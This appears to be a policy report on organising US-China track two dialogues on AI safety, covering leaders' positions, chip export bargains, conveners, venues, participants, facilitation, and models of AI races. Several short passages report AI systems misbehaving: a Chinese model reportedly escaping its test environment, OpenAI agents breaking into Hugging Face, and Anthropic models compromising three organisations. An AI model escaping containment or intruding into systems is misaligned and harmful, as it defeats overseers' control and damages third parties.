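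Trump has acted more cooperatively than his statements suggest. He agreed to official talks in May, to the incident channel in September and, according to Bessent, to human involvement in military decisions in November. That month he also told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He was wrong about China, which regulates AI and began with strict political controls. Days later in Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). This pattern suggests that he will accept cooperation when it requires little of him and lets him keep saying that he is winning.

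It may also explain why participants find his administration less engaged with track two. Trump prefers to deal with Xi himself, and a president who believes he can phone Xi and ask will not put a high value on a think tank's report. Asked in December 2025 about AI agreements with China, Trump said that he and Xi "talk about AI quite a bit" (The Zambian Observer's *TRUMP*). In the Fox interview, he said of the Beijing summit, "It's all about relationship".

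A government that is less engaged with these dialogues is not necessarily hostile to them. In November Bessent chose a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs track two dialogues, to describe the new official talks. He said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. Officials need help from outside experts on testing.

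### Xi

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" (The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg). He was offering cooperation on safety while objecting to American blacklists and export controls. He also asked for shared rules and technical standards, and Beijing is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, so he gains influence over the rules as well as a good reputation.

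Because of the speech, Chinese experts who want to discuss how humans might lose control of AI can now say that they are working on one of the president's concerns. Xi repeated the phrase to Trump in Shenzhen in November, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Sarah Beran hoped to do something similar on the American side. Before the September summit, she told KPBS that the National Committee was considering how to use whatever the two presidents said jointly to open its next track two meeting.

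Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis with Washington. A Communist Party congress will decide on his fourth term in 2027, and purges at the top of the party are taking up his attention. Beijing has therefore cultivated Trump personally. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that "Trump is Xi's best option" because other parts of the American government were pressing for tighter chip controls. China's tolerance of dialogue thus depends partly on Trump, who has two years left in office.

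### The American case against talking

American sceptics suspect that Beijing uses talks to stall. According to Kimmel, who does not share their conclusion, they argue that China has little reason to make concessions in direct talks, and that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which in some areas is almost certainly what Beijing wants. On this view, talks also let China look responsible while it puts off binding rules.

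Talks can delay American action only if Washington waits while they continue. The Commerce Department issued its new chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, so the talks evidently did not stop the rules. The Taiwan arms package is a better example for the sceptics, because Trump held it back. Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to "talk but do nothing", in which case the Americans would be stalling too.

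Sceptics also argue that the two sides use the same words for different things. In his July speech Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American engineer may take this to mean a model that does what its operators intend. A Chinese official may also mean technology that foreign powers cannot cut off or use against China. An agreement built on such words would not commit either side to anything specific. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House said that they had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept writing "artificial intelligence" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

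This is a good argument against signing an agreement quickly, but a weaker one against experts meeting, because meetings are a good way for them to find out what the other side means by a word, as the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary showed.

The sceptics also point to broken promises. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Emergency lines have a poor record too. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on one, but the Chinese military did not put the call through.

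One reply is to choose subjects that depend less on promises. If two laboratories exchange methods for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, each benefits immediately and neither has to trust the other's future conduct. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, makes a related argument that the proposed system of AI incident warnings requires no trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He says that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help clarify what had happened. But Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, asks whether anyone will use the system effectively, and the record so far seems to justify his doubt. Both men spoke to The Straits Times for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

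The remaining complaints are that China copies American models, releases powerful models that anyone can download, and trains models to fit authoritarian values. Kimmel accepts these as fair but would deal with them elsewhere. Disputes over export controls can stay in the economic talks, and he thinks Washington should develop its own countermeasures to censorship, on which the two sides will never agree. That leaves other subjects on which a failure would hurt both countries.

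Kimmel also polled former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and participants in track two dialogues on AI safety. He asked both groups to rate the value and feasibility of twelve possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The track two participants were more optimistic on nearly every subject.

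The former officials may be more pessimistic because they know how such talks fail, or because they learned their pessimism in disputes where the two sides' interests clashed more than they do over AI safety. The track two participants are not neutral either, since few people give up their time for meetings they think are useless. A convener should probably give more weight to the former officials on what a government will accept, and to the participants on the technical problems.

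### The Chinese case against talking

Chinese sceptics fear that AI safety is a pretext for containing China. Before the official talks resumed, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that they could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. Washington had already cited national security to justify blacklists and chip controls, and it could use safety in the same way.

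The argument is strongest for limits on development, because a country in second place that agrees to stop where it is also agrees to stay second. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits from behind. Openness also harms the weaker side more, because it reveals how far behind it is. American officials say they want to keep their lead. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, in the same interview in which he welcomed the agreement on human control, AsiaOne reported.

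The reply to the Chinese sceptics is that China needs AI safety for its own benefit. Chinese models can also escape their test environments, as Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reportedly did in 2026 (German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*). The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites. Retired general Jack Shanahan has noticed that Chinese participants in the dialogues he attends now say that AI is too important to leave undiscussed, even though they are behind in some areas.

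This answers the claim that safety is merely an American idea, but some American proposals would still hold China back. Chinese sceptics have little to fear from exchanging testing methods or warnings about accidents. They have more reason to resist a cap on computing power, whatever its purpose.

### Trading chips for safety

China wants advanced chips and the United States wants safer Chinese AI, so an obvious bargain would be for Washington to ease its export controls if Beijing commits to stronger safety measures. Putnam's theory gives this idea some support, because linking two issues can make possible a deal that could not be reached on either alone. A Chinese leader who could not win domestic support for safety rules as a favour to America might win it for the same rules in exchange for better chips.

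Nearly everyone who has written about the coming talks rejects such a deal. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, recalls that Washington refused one in 2024 and argues that it should refuse again. He thinks both countries now have their own reasons to manage extreme risks. He points out that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for these risks, and that a founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his own company's. Thorbecke objects to such a deal because risks that cross borders should not become bargaining chips.

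Trading chips for safety promises also raises practical objections. An exporter can count the chips, but outsiders have no good way to check whether a laboratory has kept a promise about safety. China would also keep the chips if the agreement broke down. The bargain would reward countries for neglecting safety, since the less a country did unprompted, the more it could demand in return. It would also reinforce the Chinese sceptics' view that China works on safety for America's benefit.

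Some Chinese experts also want to keep chip exports separate from the AI talks. Sun said in May 2026 that holding separate meetings on chip exports "may help create a better atmosphere" for the AI talks (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). This position is milder than Singer's because it leaves Beijing free to press its case on chips at those meetings.

The value of what Washington can offer China has been changing. Washington already licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, to China without asking for safety commitments, and Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to build their own supply. Renting computers abroad may matter more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of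 2027, and the November rules restrict such rentals. So Washington may now have more to offer than it did in the spring, but a president who had just tightened the rules after a spy scandal would find it hard to loosen them in exchange for a promise.

Even when organizers announce that a dialogue on AI safety will be kept separate from chip restrictions, the separation is hard to maintain. Computing power largely determines how capable a country's AI can become, and a Chinese participant who has just read about new restrictions will bring them up even if they are not on the agenda. Each dialogue will probably spend some time on chips without trying to settle the matter.

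### The copying accusations

On 8 September 2026 three American government agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless". The White House had made similar charges of "industrial-scale" theft before the Beijing summit in May.

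These accusations support the American sceptics' claim that China takes what it can while talking about cooperation. They also affect who can attend dialogues, because an American company may now hesitate to seat its staff beside an Alibaba employee. If Washington carries out its threat of sanctions, companies will also have to consider whether such contact is legal.

Cancelling meetings would do little to prevent copying, however, because a company can distil a rival's model without meeting anyone. The charge that Beijing knew is also less certain than the charge against the companies, since the agencies said only that Beijing likely knew. Neither government treated the dispute as a reason to end the AI dialogue. On 20 September, twelve days after the accusation, Bessent said after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that it would continue. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy,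 suggested that later meetings could take up distillation itself.

### Company leaders

On 12 September, four days after the accusation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He also wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" for America and the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it.

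A company leader has commercial reasons to endorse a general slowdown, because a company loses far fewer customers and researchers if its competitors slow down too than if it slows down alone. Thorbecke observes that these leaders often name China as the reason they cannot stop, although the strongest pressure comes from one another. They had also been embarrassed that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three organisations.

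The American president suggests that critics of AI may be serving Beijing, so a chief executive who asks for restraint has to show that he is not. He can do so by warning about China in the same essay and saying that America must stay ahead. The warning also helps him argue for chip controls, which weaken his Chinese competitors.

None of this proves that the leaders are insincere, and some have made real sacrifices. In late September OpenAI delayed its latest model after its researchers raised safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. Yet the only agreement the companies signed with Trump that month was a voluntary accord to police themselves, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports, and they were still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Nvidia has a different interest.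 Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned to the post in November after Trump lobbied for him, is one of the most prominent American supporters of selling advanced chips to China.

KPBS reported that week that the companies' call for a global slowdown "did not go over well in China". This was probably because Chinese readers also saw Amodei's warning of a Chinese lead. The warning could reassure Washington, but in Beijing it made the slowdown look like a plan to keep China second. Chen said China regards this "zero sum" thinking as the main problem in the competition.

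Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer either. Only five of the country's ten leading developers published any safety test results with a new model in the past year, according to Concordia AI. A company that has fewer chips than its American competitors and is trying to catch up would lose more than they would by pausing. Its staff may still have good reasons to discuss testing or accidents with American engineers, but are unlikely to welcome an invitation to discuss the slowdown first.

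## Choosing the convener, the money, the place and the participants

Who sends an invitation, who pays for the flight and who else will be there can all affect whether a Chinese engineer agrees to come and discuss testing. An organiser has to settle these matters early because most are hard to change later. Experienced people have written advice on them, but the evidence behind it is thin.

Guest and colleagues based their 2023 guide on published accounts of similar events, handbooks on track two diplomacy and their own judgement. They say that they had limited experience of such dialogues and that their search for similar events was not systematic. They found only three that were similar enough to use. The first was Pugwash. The second was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for combining genetic material from different sources, but only 12 of its 139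 participants came from countries not allied with the United States. The third was a series of workshops on AI ethics for Eastern and Western participants, which began in 2019 and did not focus on catastrophic risks.

The handbooks, chiefly Jones's and Burgess and Burgess's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (2010), deal with violent conflicts, and the research on unofficial dialogue is weak. Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, complained that practitioners seldom describe their workshops in enough detail for others to repeat them. A review of earlier studies, *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, called the theory "rudimentary" and warned against assuming that the method works. These sources show which mistakes earlier organisers made, but not whether a dialogue in Singapore would achieve more than the same dialogue in Beijing.

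### The convener

Two institutions, one from each country, can convene a dialogue together, or a single neutral organisation can invite both sides. Brookings and Tsinghua are one such pair, and the National Committee on US-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund are another. The second pair held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, with chips and AI on the agenda, according to the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

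Each host in a pair knows which experts its own government listens to, and can tell officials about the meeting before they hear of it from someone hostile. For similar reasons, Burgess and Burgess urge outside organisers to find local partners, who understand the culture and stay in touch with participants after the outsiders leave. The two hosts do not have to trust each other much. Edelman says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" (Brookings).

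The weakness of paired hosts is that each usually picks its own delegation, and the two groups may want to discuss different things. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says this happened at the official Geneva talks of 2024. Paired hosts can reduce the risk by exchanging draft guest lists and agendas before inviting anyone. If the opening session consists of prepared statements, the hosts probably did not do this well enough.

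A neutral convener can choose each participant and interrupt both sides with equal authority. But it has to earn access that a national institution already has, and participants will wonder what it wants. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to explain their motives at the start, because trust suffers if a different motive emerges later. Burgess and Burgess note that a well-paid mediator may seem to want a settlement for the money. If one side starts sending junior people or keeps asking who is behind the meeting, it may no longer believe the convener is neutral.

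An organiser can also combine the two models by having a pair of national hosts recruit the participants and an outsider run the sessions. This is probably the safest choice for a new dialogue between Americans and Chinese, though three organisations have to agree on every decision. Hosts that have worked together for years may not need the outsider.

### The money

Dialogues cost little by the standards of diplomacy, and most of the money goes on airfares and meeting expenses. Peter Jones, who wrote the handbook, said in Canadian Government Executive that large foundations and some governments have traditionally paid for them. He advises conveners to refuse money that comes with conditions and to be completely open about who is paying. In his experience, conveners who act as someone else's agent soon lose their reputation and cannot continue.

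Guest and colleagues call a foundation non-partisan if people do not strongly associate it with a political party, or with a hawkish or dovish stance towards the other countries in the dialogue. By this test, a foundation that campaigns for tighter chip controls would be a poor choice for a dialogue with China, and one that campaigns against them could discredit the dialogue in Washington. Funding from an AI company has a similar problem, because competitors may suspect that the company wants an agreement that suits its products. Funding from either government would make the meeting look like that government's channel.

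Private foundations are therefore the natural source of funding. Several donors are better than one, as Pugwash learned from its dependence on Eaton. Paired conveners can also pay for their own delegations, so that participants don't have to explain at home why a rival's institution paid for their travel.

The funding also has to last, because most of the benefits that practitioners describe depend on people meeting repeatedly, and a convener with money for only one meeting cannot promise participants a second. Inclusive Peace (2023) found that sporadic funding was one reason ideas from unofficial meetings did not reach the official peace talks in Yemen and Syria. The comparison is loose, since those were civil wars with stalled negotiations.

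Donors can reasonably ask what they are paying for. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* complains that supporters talk about "building trust" without explaining how trust leads to a change in policy. A convener should be able to name the officials who might use the results and the participants who could reach them. But Burgess and Burgess warn that grant holders can become so anxious to please a donor that they neglect the people they are supposed to serve. This has probably happened if the agenda still follows the grant application after participants have asked for something else, and a donor's wish to approve the guest list is a clearer warning.

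### The place

Jones recommends a venue that participants can reach easily, with good flights and manageable visa rules. It should be comfortable, offer chances for shared meals and excursions, and give neither side symbolic control. Guest and colleagues, who pass on this advice, suggest Singapore and Switzerland because both have fairly good relations with the United States and China. That judgement dates from 2023, so an organiser should check the visa rules before booking. Burgess and Burgess also recommend a place far enough from participants' offices that they cannot slip away to work.

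Meeting in Beijing or Washington has advantages too. Half the participants hardly have to travel and can brief officials the next morning. The National Committee's dialogue met in Beijing in 2025, and the Track 1.5 dialogue that MLex reported took place there in August 2026. Alternating between the capitals keeps either side from always being the guest.

The host government decides who gets a visa, and visitors may speak less freely in a city where they expect surveillance. Burgess and Burgess observe that when relations worsen, which is when unofficial contact matters most, officials are likely to refuse visas for travel "to the other side". They recommend places where people can meet without asking for official permission. An organiser who has held meetings only in the two capitals may have no venue available in a crisis.

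A convener can also schedule the dialogue around an international conference, such as the 2026 United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva, where Edelman and Xiao appeared on stage together. Participants who are already going to the conference have an ordinary reason to travel, and the convener can book a private room nearby for the days before or after it.

A bad choice of location tends to affect attendance. If several people from the same side cancel in the last week or ask to join by video, the organiser should find out whether the location is the reason, even if they give a different one.

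### Scientists, former officials and company staff

Guest and colleagues designed their advice for dialogues mainly among people with technical backgrounds in AI. They argue that technical problems more often have clear right answers, which people from rival countries can look for together. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought the scientists there found the technical sessions especially interesting and so took the whole conference more seriously. But foreign policy and military experts have dominated the AI dialogues, which an essay in China-US Focus argues can narrow the discussion to geopolitics and national security.

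Jones says that retired officials are free to think unconventionally but remain credible with their former colleagues, who will at least consider their new ideas. But there are not many of them, and they tend to think alike. He describes an "autonomy dilemma" in which people close to government can pass ideas on easily but may have few new ones, while independent people may have better ideas that no official trusts.

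The shortage is probably getting worse. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's current count of twelve track two dialogues on AI between China and the West, and many of their organisers must want the same well-connected guests. Burgess and Burgess have seen that when a conflict attracts too many organisers, local people tire of repeating themselves to the same audience, and some shop around for the forum most likely to give them what they want.

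Company staff know what a safety test costs and whether engineers could carry out a proposal. But they can rarely make commitments for their employers, and the other side may not realise this. If a researcher argues for caution in the meeting and her company releases a risky model a month later, her counterparts may conclude that she misled them. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend making clear from the start how little influence some participants have over their organisations.

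To reach decision-makers, a convener also needs several people whose contacts cover different parts of each government. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) pointed out that neither government has a single body that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and industrial policy. A retired general may have contacts in the defence ministry but know nobody who understands model testing. The convener can ask each candidate which officials they would brief after the dialogue and when they last briefed them.

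A sensible group for a dialogue on AI safety would have a majority of scientists and engineers, with enough former officials to say which ideas a government might take up. The group has failed to balance the two sides of Jones's dilemma if participants start exchanging their governments' official positions, or if they produce interesting proposals but nobody can name an official who would read them.

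### Hawks as well as doves

People who already believe in cooperation are the easiest to recruit, but Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with diverse views of the rival country, because hawkish audiences at home will ignore a group that looks uniformly dovish. They concede that this matters less when the names stay confidential. Burgess and Burgess add that talking only to moderates cannot change the minds of people with more extreme views.

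A hawk can also tell the group which proposals would fail at home. A hawk's support might protect the other participants from being called naive, because American voters find conciliation more convincing when it comes from a hawk, though the experiments on this were about political leaders rather than dialogue participants.

A participant can be too hostile to be useful. Burgess and Burgess advise organisers to talk to candidates before inviting them, because people with no interest in the purpose of a meeting are likely to disrupt it. Someone who deeply distrusts the Chinese government but wants to prevent an accident between two military AI systems would be a valuable guest, unlike someone who thinks that Americans should not talk to Chinese scientists at all. An American convener may find it hard to judge who counts as a hawk in China, where experts have less freedom to criticise official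 policy, and will need a Chinese partner's advice.

A group with too few hawks can be pleasant to run because its members agree quickly, but the organiser discovers the objections only when the participants take the result home.

### Third countries

A convener who wants to influence the United States and China may still want participants from elsewhere. Other countries have AI expertise and will make some of the rules, and many of them doubt the legitimacy of meetings that only great powers attend. Guest and colleagues also think that a wider group makes participants less likely to see the discussion as zero-sum. Including other countries gives American and Chinese participants some protection at home, because a scientist who attended an international meeting on AI accidents is harder to portray as someone who went to negotiate with a rival.

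Including more countries makes agreement harder, because they bring more interests and opinions. The group may also tilt towards the United States. Guest and colleagues cite a 2022 count of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research. Apart from the United States and China, only India was not clearly an American ally. Suppose a convener invites six Americans, six Chinese and six leading researchers from other countries. If the convener chooses the last six by research output alone, nearly all of them will probably come from American allies, and the Chinese participants may feel outnumbered by twelve to six.

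The convener can correct the imbalance by inviting people from neutral countries or from countries close to China. But fewer of them may have the relevant expertise, and the discussion may suffer. The convener can also hold some sessions with everyone and others with only the Americans and Chinese. The wider group can discuss a general question, such as how to report AI accidents, and the smaller one can discuss what a warning between Washington and Beijing should contain.

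Whether to include participants from third countries depends on the dialogue's purpose. A dialogue about the risk that military AI could start a war between the two countries has little need for them, but one about safety testing would lose a lot of knowledge without them. If the Chinese participants begin to answer as a bloc, or if every draft becomes vaguer to satisfy one more country, the group probably includes too many countries or is badly balanced.

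### The facilitator's work

The person who runs the sessions has to stop them from becoming a negotiation. The standard method is the problem-solving workshop, which the psychologist Herbert Kelman used with Israelis and Palestinians from 1971 onwards. Participants put their governments' positions aside, work out together what causes the dispute, and only then look for ways to deal with it, whereas in a negotiation each side states a position and gives up as little of it as possible.

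In talks about warning each other of AI accidents, bargainers would argue about how many kinds of accident each side must report. Problem-solvers would first ask what each government would need to know, in the hour after an AI system attacked its power grid, to tell an accident from an act of war. Both sides may then find that some reports are more useful to them than either had assumed.

Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that such a workshop is meant to create equality among participants, a common purpose, a sense that they need each other to succeed, and rules that steer them towards cooperative analysis. To promote equality, Burgess and Burgess recommend addressing everyone the same way, by title or by first name, arranging the seats so that no group looks subordinate, and giving the weaker side extra time and help to prepare.

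In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, Kelman and Cohen (1976) named three kinds of contribution a facilitator can make, which Jones later adopted. Theoretical inputs give the group a concept or finding it lacks, such as the result of a published safety test in an AI dialogue. Content observations interpret what people are saying, for example by pointing out that two speakers mean different things by "control". Process observations are about how the meeting is going. Jones once worked with two groups that each thought its own side's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each expected the other to move first. He pointed this out, and the deadlock broke. American and Chinese participants could easily make the same mistake.

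Facilitators should rely less on some methods they may have learned elsewhere. Rouhana found that some workshops deal with participants' feelings, others with their stereotypes of each other, and others with the political dispute. People who have come for political analysis may resent being asked about their feelings, and machine-learning researchers probably would too. Methods also tend to work less well in other cultures. John Paul Lederach, an experienced mediator who speaks fluent Spanish, prepared a training exercise in Guatemala that he thought suited the local culture. A participant told the two people who had acted it out that they "looked like gringos". Lederach has worked with local partners ever since.

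When the whole group is stuck, the facilitator can give the question to a smaller group. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a larger group of their countrymen could not, because they share an unusual experience. In an AI dialogue, people who test models for dangerous abilities could form such a group. Burgess and Burgess would also use small groups for subjects too technical or politically charged for the whole group, or postpone a hard subject until participants know each other better.

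The strongest claim for the method concerns a group of influential Israelis and Palestinians who met from 1990 to 1993, shortly before the Oslo agreement between their leaders. Kelman believed that his workshops had trained people to negotiate with the other side, supplied ideas and improved the political atmosphere. Burgess and Burgess report that many others also credit them. But Rouhana warns that people in this field have strong reasons to overestimate their own effect. Jones writes that the field has no agreed standards for training facilitators, who mostly learn by assisting someone more experienced. A convener should therefore watch candidates at work before hiring one. A poor facilitator is fairly easy to spot because participants address all their remarks to the chair instead of one another.

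### Interpreters and glossaries

Many Chinese AI researchers speak good English, and inviting only those who do saves time and money. But it excludes some of the best people and probably favours those who already have many Western contacts. Interpreters let others take part but slow the conversation down. Guest and colleagues recommend interpreters who know machine learning as well as both languages.

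Even fluent speakers can misunderstand each other. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese speaker proposing a meeting on "AI *anquan*" could mean accidents, cyberattacks or threats to the state. Guest and colleagues say that slightly wrong translations of Chinese policy documents have already contributed to misunderstandings in the United States.

A shared glossary, like the one from Brookings and Tsinghua, can prevent some of this. Guest and colleagues report that a shared glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. Participants in AI dialogues still discuss terminology, and Xiao's podcast for CISS in May 2026 had a segment on it. A convener could ask a small group to define ten or twenty words before the first meeting and send the draft to the interpreters. If participants agree on a sentence unusually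 quickly, someone should translate it back into the other language before they treat it as settled.

### Who comes back

After the first meeting, the organiser has to decide whom to invite again. Burgess and Burgess regard turnover mainly as a problem, because a replacement has missed the experiences that led the others to trust each other. Guest and colleagues see advantages both in keeping the same people and in inviting new ones, who create new relationships and may bring expertise that a later meeting needs.

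Replacing participants between meetings lets more people meet each other, but fewer pairs meet repeatedly. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), so if the same people attend four meetings, all 190 pairs meet four times. Suppose instead that ten core members always attend and the organiser replaces the other ten each time. The first meeting brings 190 pairs together, and each later one adds 145 new pairs: 100 between newcomers and core members, and 45 among the newcomers. After four meetings, 625 pairs have met, but only the 45 pairs within the core have met four times.

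| Places that change hands at each new meeting | People who attend at least once | Pairs who meet at least once | Pairs who meet four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 190 | 190 |
| 5 | 35 | 445 | 105 |
| 10 | 50 | 625 | 45 |
| All 20 | 80 | 760 | 0 |

Many of these pairs are compatriots who could have met at home. If half of the core and half of the newcomers come from each country, the pattern with ten replacements brings together 325 American-Chinese pairs, only 25 of which meet four times. The figures also overstate contact under every pattern, because two people in a room of twenty may never speak to each other.

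A fixed group suits work that needs trust and memory, such as drafting a text or discussing military accidents. It also suits subjects on which progress is slow. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, says that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before progress suddenly comes. People who attend only once are likely to miss it. Replacing everybody suits a convener who wants as many researchers as possible to know someone on the other side whom they could call after an accident. A compromise is to keep a stable core and change the guests, so that the core can teach newcomers the rules and the newcomers can bring recent technical knowledge.

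Some turnover among participants is necessary because AI changes quickly, and a researcher who left a leading laboratory three years ago may no longer know how its systems work. An organiser can tell that turnover is too low when members can predict one another's speeches, and too high when they spend the first day of each meeting on introductions and on arguments that an earlier group had settled.

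## Deciding what may be discussed

Researchers with recent experience at a leading laboratory bring the most current knowledge to a dialogue, but they could also give away the most. The organiser therefore has to decide before the meeting which subjects they can discuss freely, which they can discuss only from published work, and which to leave out. Several research groups have proposed ways to choose, each looking at a different part of the problem.

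### Two ways to say too much

IAPS uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to illustrate capability diffusion, the spread of knowledge about how to build more powerful AI systems. In this method, people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those. This makes the model both safer and more useful to its operators, so a scientist who explained the details to a rival to prevent accidents would also improve the rival's products, and perhaps its weapons.

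Safety research can make models more capable even when nobody expects it to. Work on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give an example from testing. To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators first have to get it to perform as well as it can. Telling a model to "think step by step" improves its performance on many tasks, and some developers have built the instruction into their products.

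Unintended disclosure, which means revealing a country's or company's AI capabilities against its government's wishes, can happen without any technical detail. Suppose an American participant mentions that her agency has moved much of its research budget into stopping false data from misleading the AI that balances the power grid. She has not said how the system works, but a Chinese participant could reasonably conclude that it is easy to fool. If his military hears of the remark, it will know to target that system. Revealing a strength can also do harm. If a country is known for its good AI cyber defences, its rivals may invest in weapons that don't depend on computers.

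Talking about precautions can also mislead listeners. If a company scientist says that her employer has begun testing whether its models can design pathogens, her listeners may wrongly assume that the models are close to being able to, and their government could act on that mistake. Some participants deliberately reveal information because they think it will build trust. IAPS counts this as unintended disclosure too if the government did not want the information released.

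An organiser can reduce diffusion by keeping technical details off the agenda. Disclosure is harder to prevent, because a listener can learn something from the subjects a participant chooses to raise.

### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

Disclosure might also make an accident more likely for everyone, because developers who learn how close their rivals are could respond by cutting corners on safety. Two mathematical models of this risk seem at first to disagree.

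*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

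A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. A large lead in skill can outweigh this when µ is 2, but no difference in skill can when µ is 0.5.

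Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three levels of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the table, n is the number of teams, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the best two teams. The risks of disaster are for two teams and are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk if e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, µ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
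|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | µ/(en) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The formula in the last row shows why a close race is dangerous when everyone knows where the teams stand. If the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the second team can overtake only by setting its own level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e. With full enmity, the leader runs an 80 percent risk of disaster if the gap is 0.2 and a 20 percent risk if it is 0.8.

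When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so secrecy is safer than openness in the first two columns. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, though they noted that openness is safer than secrecy in the last column, where enmity is low and skill matters little. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model.

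Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this structure for a race between two states but added luck. In their version the state with the higher score, k, does not always win. The probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the result comes closer to the earlier model, in which the higher score always wins. Suppose that two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. If m is 50, it rises to 99.3 percent.

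This difference largely explains why the two papers reach different conclusions. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut precautions to win. If luck matters a lot, cutting precautions gains little, and the relaxing effect is stronger. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found that openness is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety work affects the risk more relative to the winner's.

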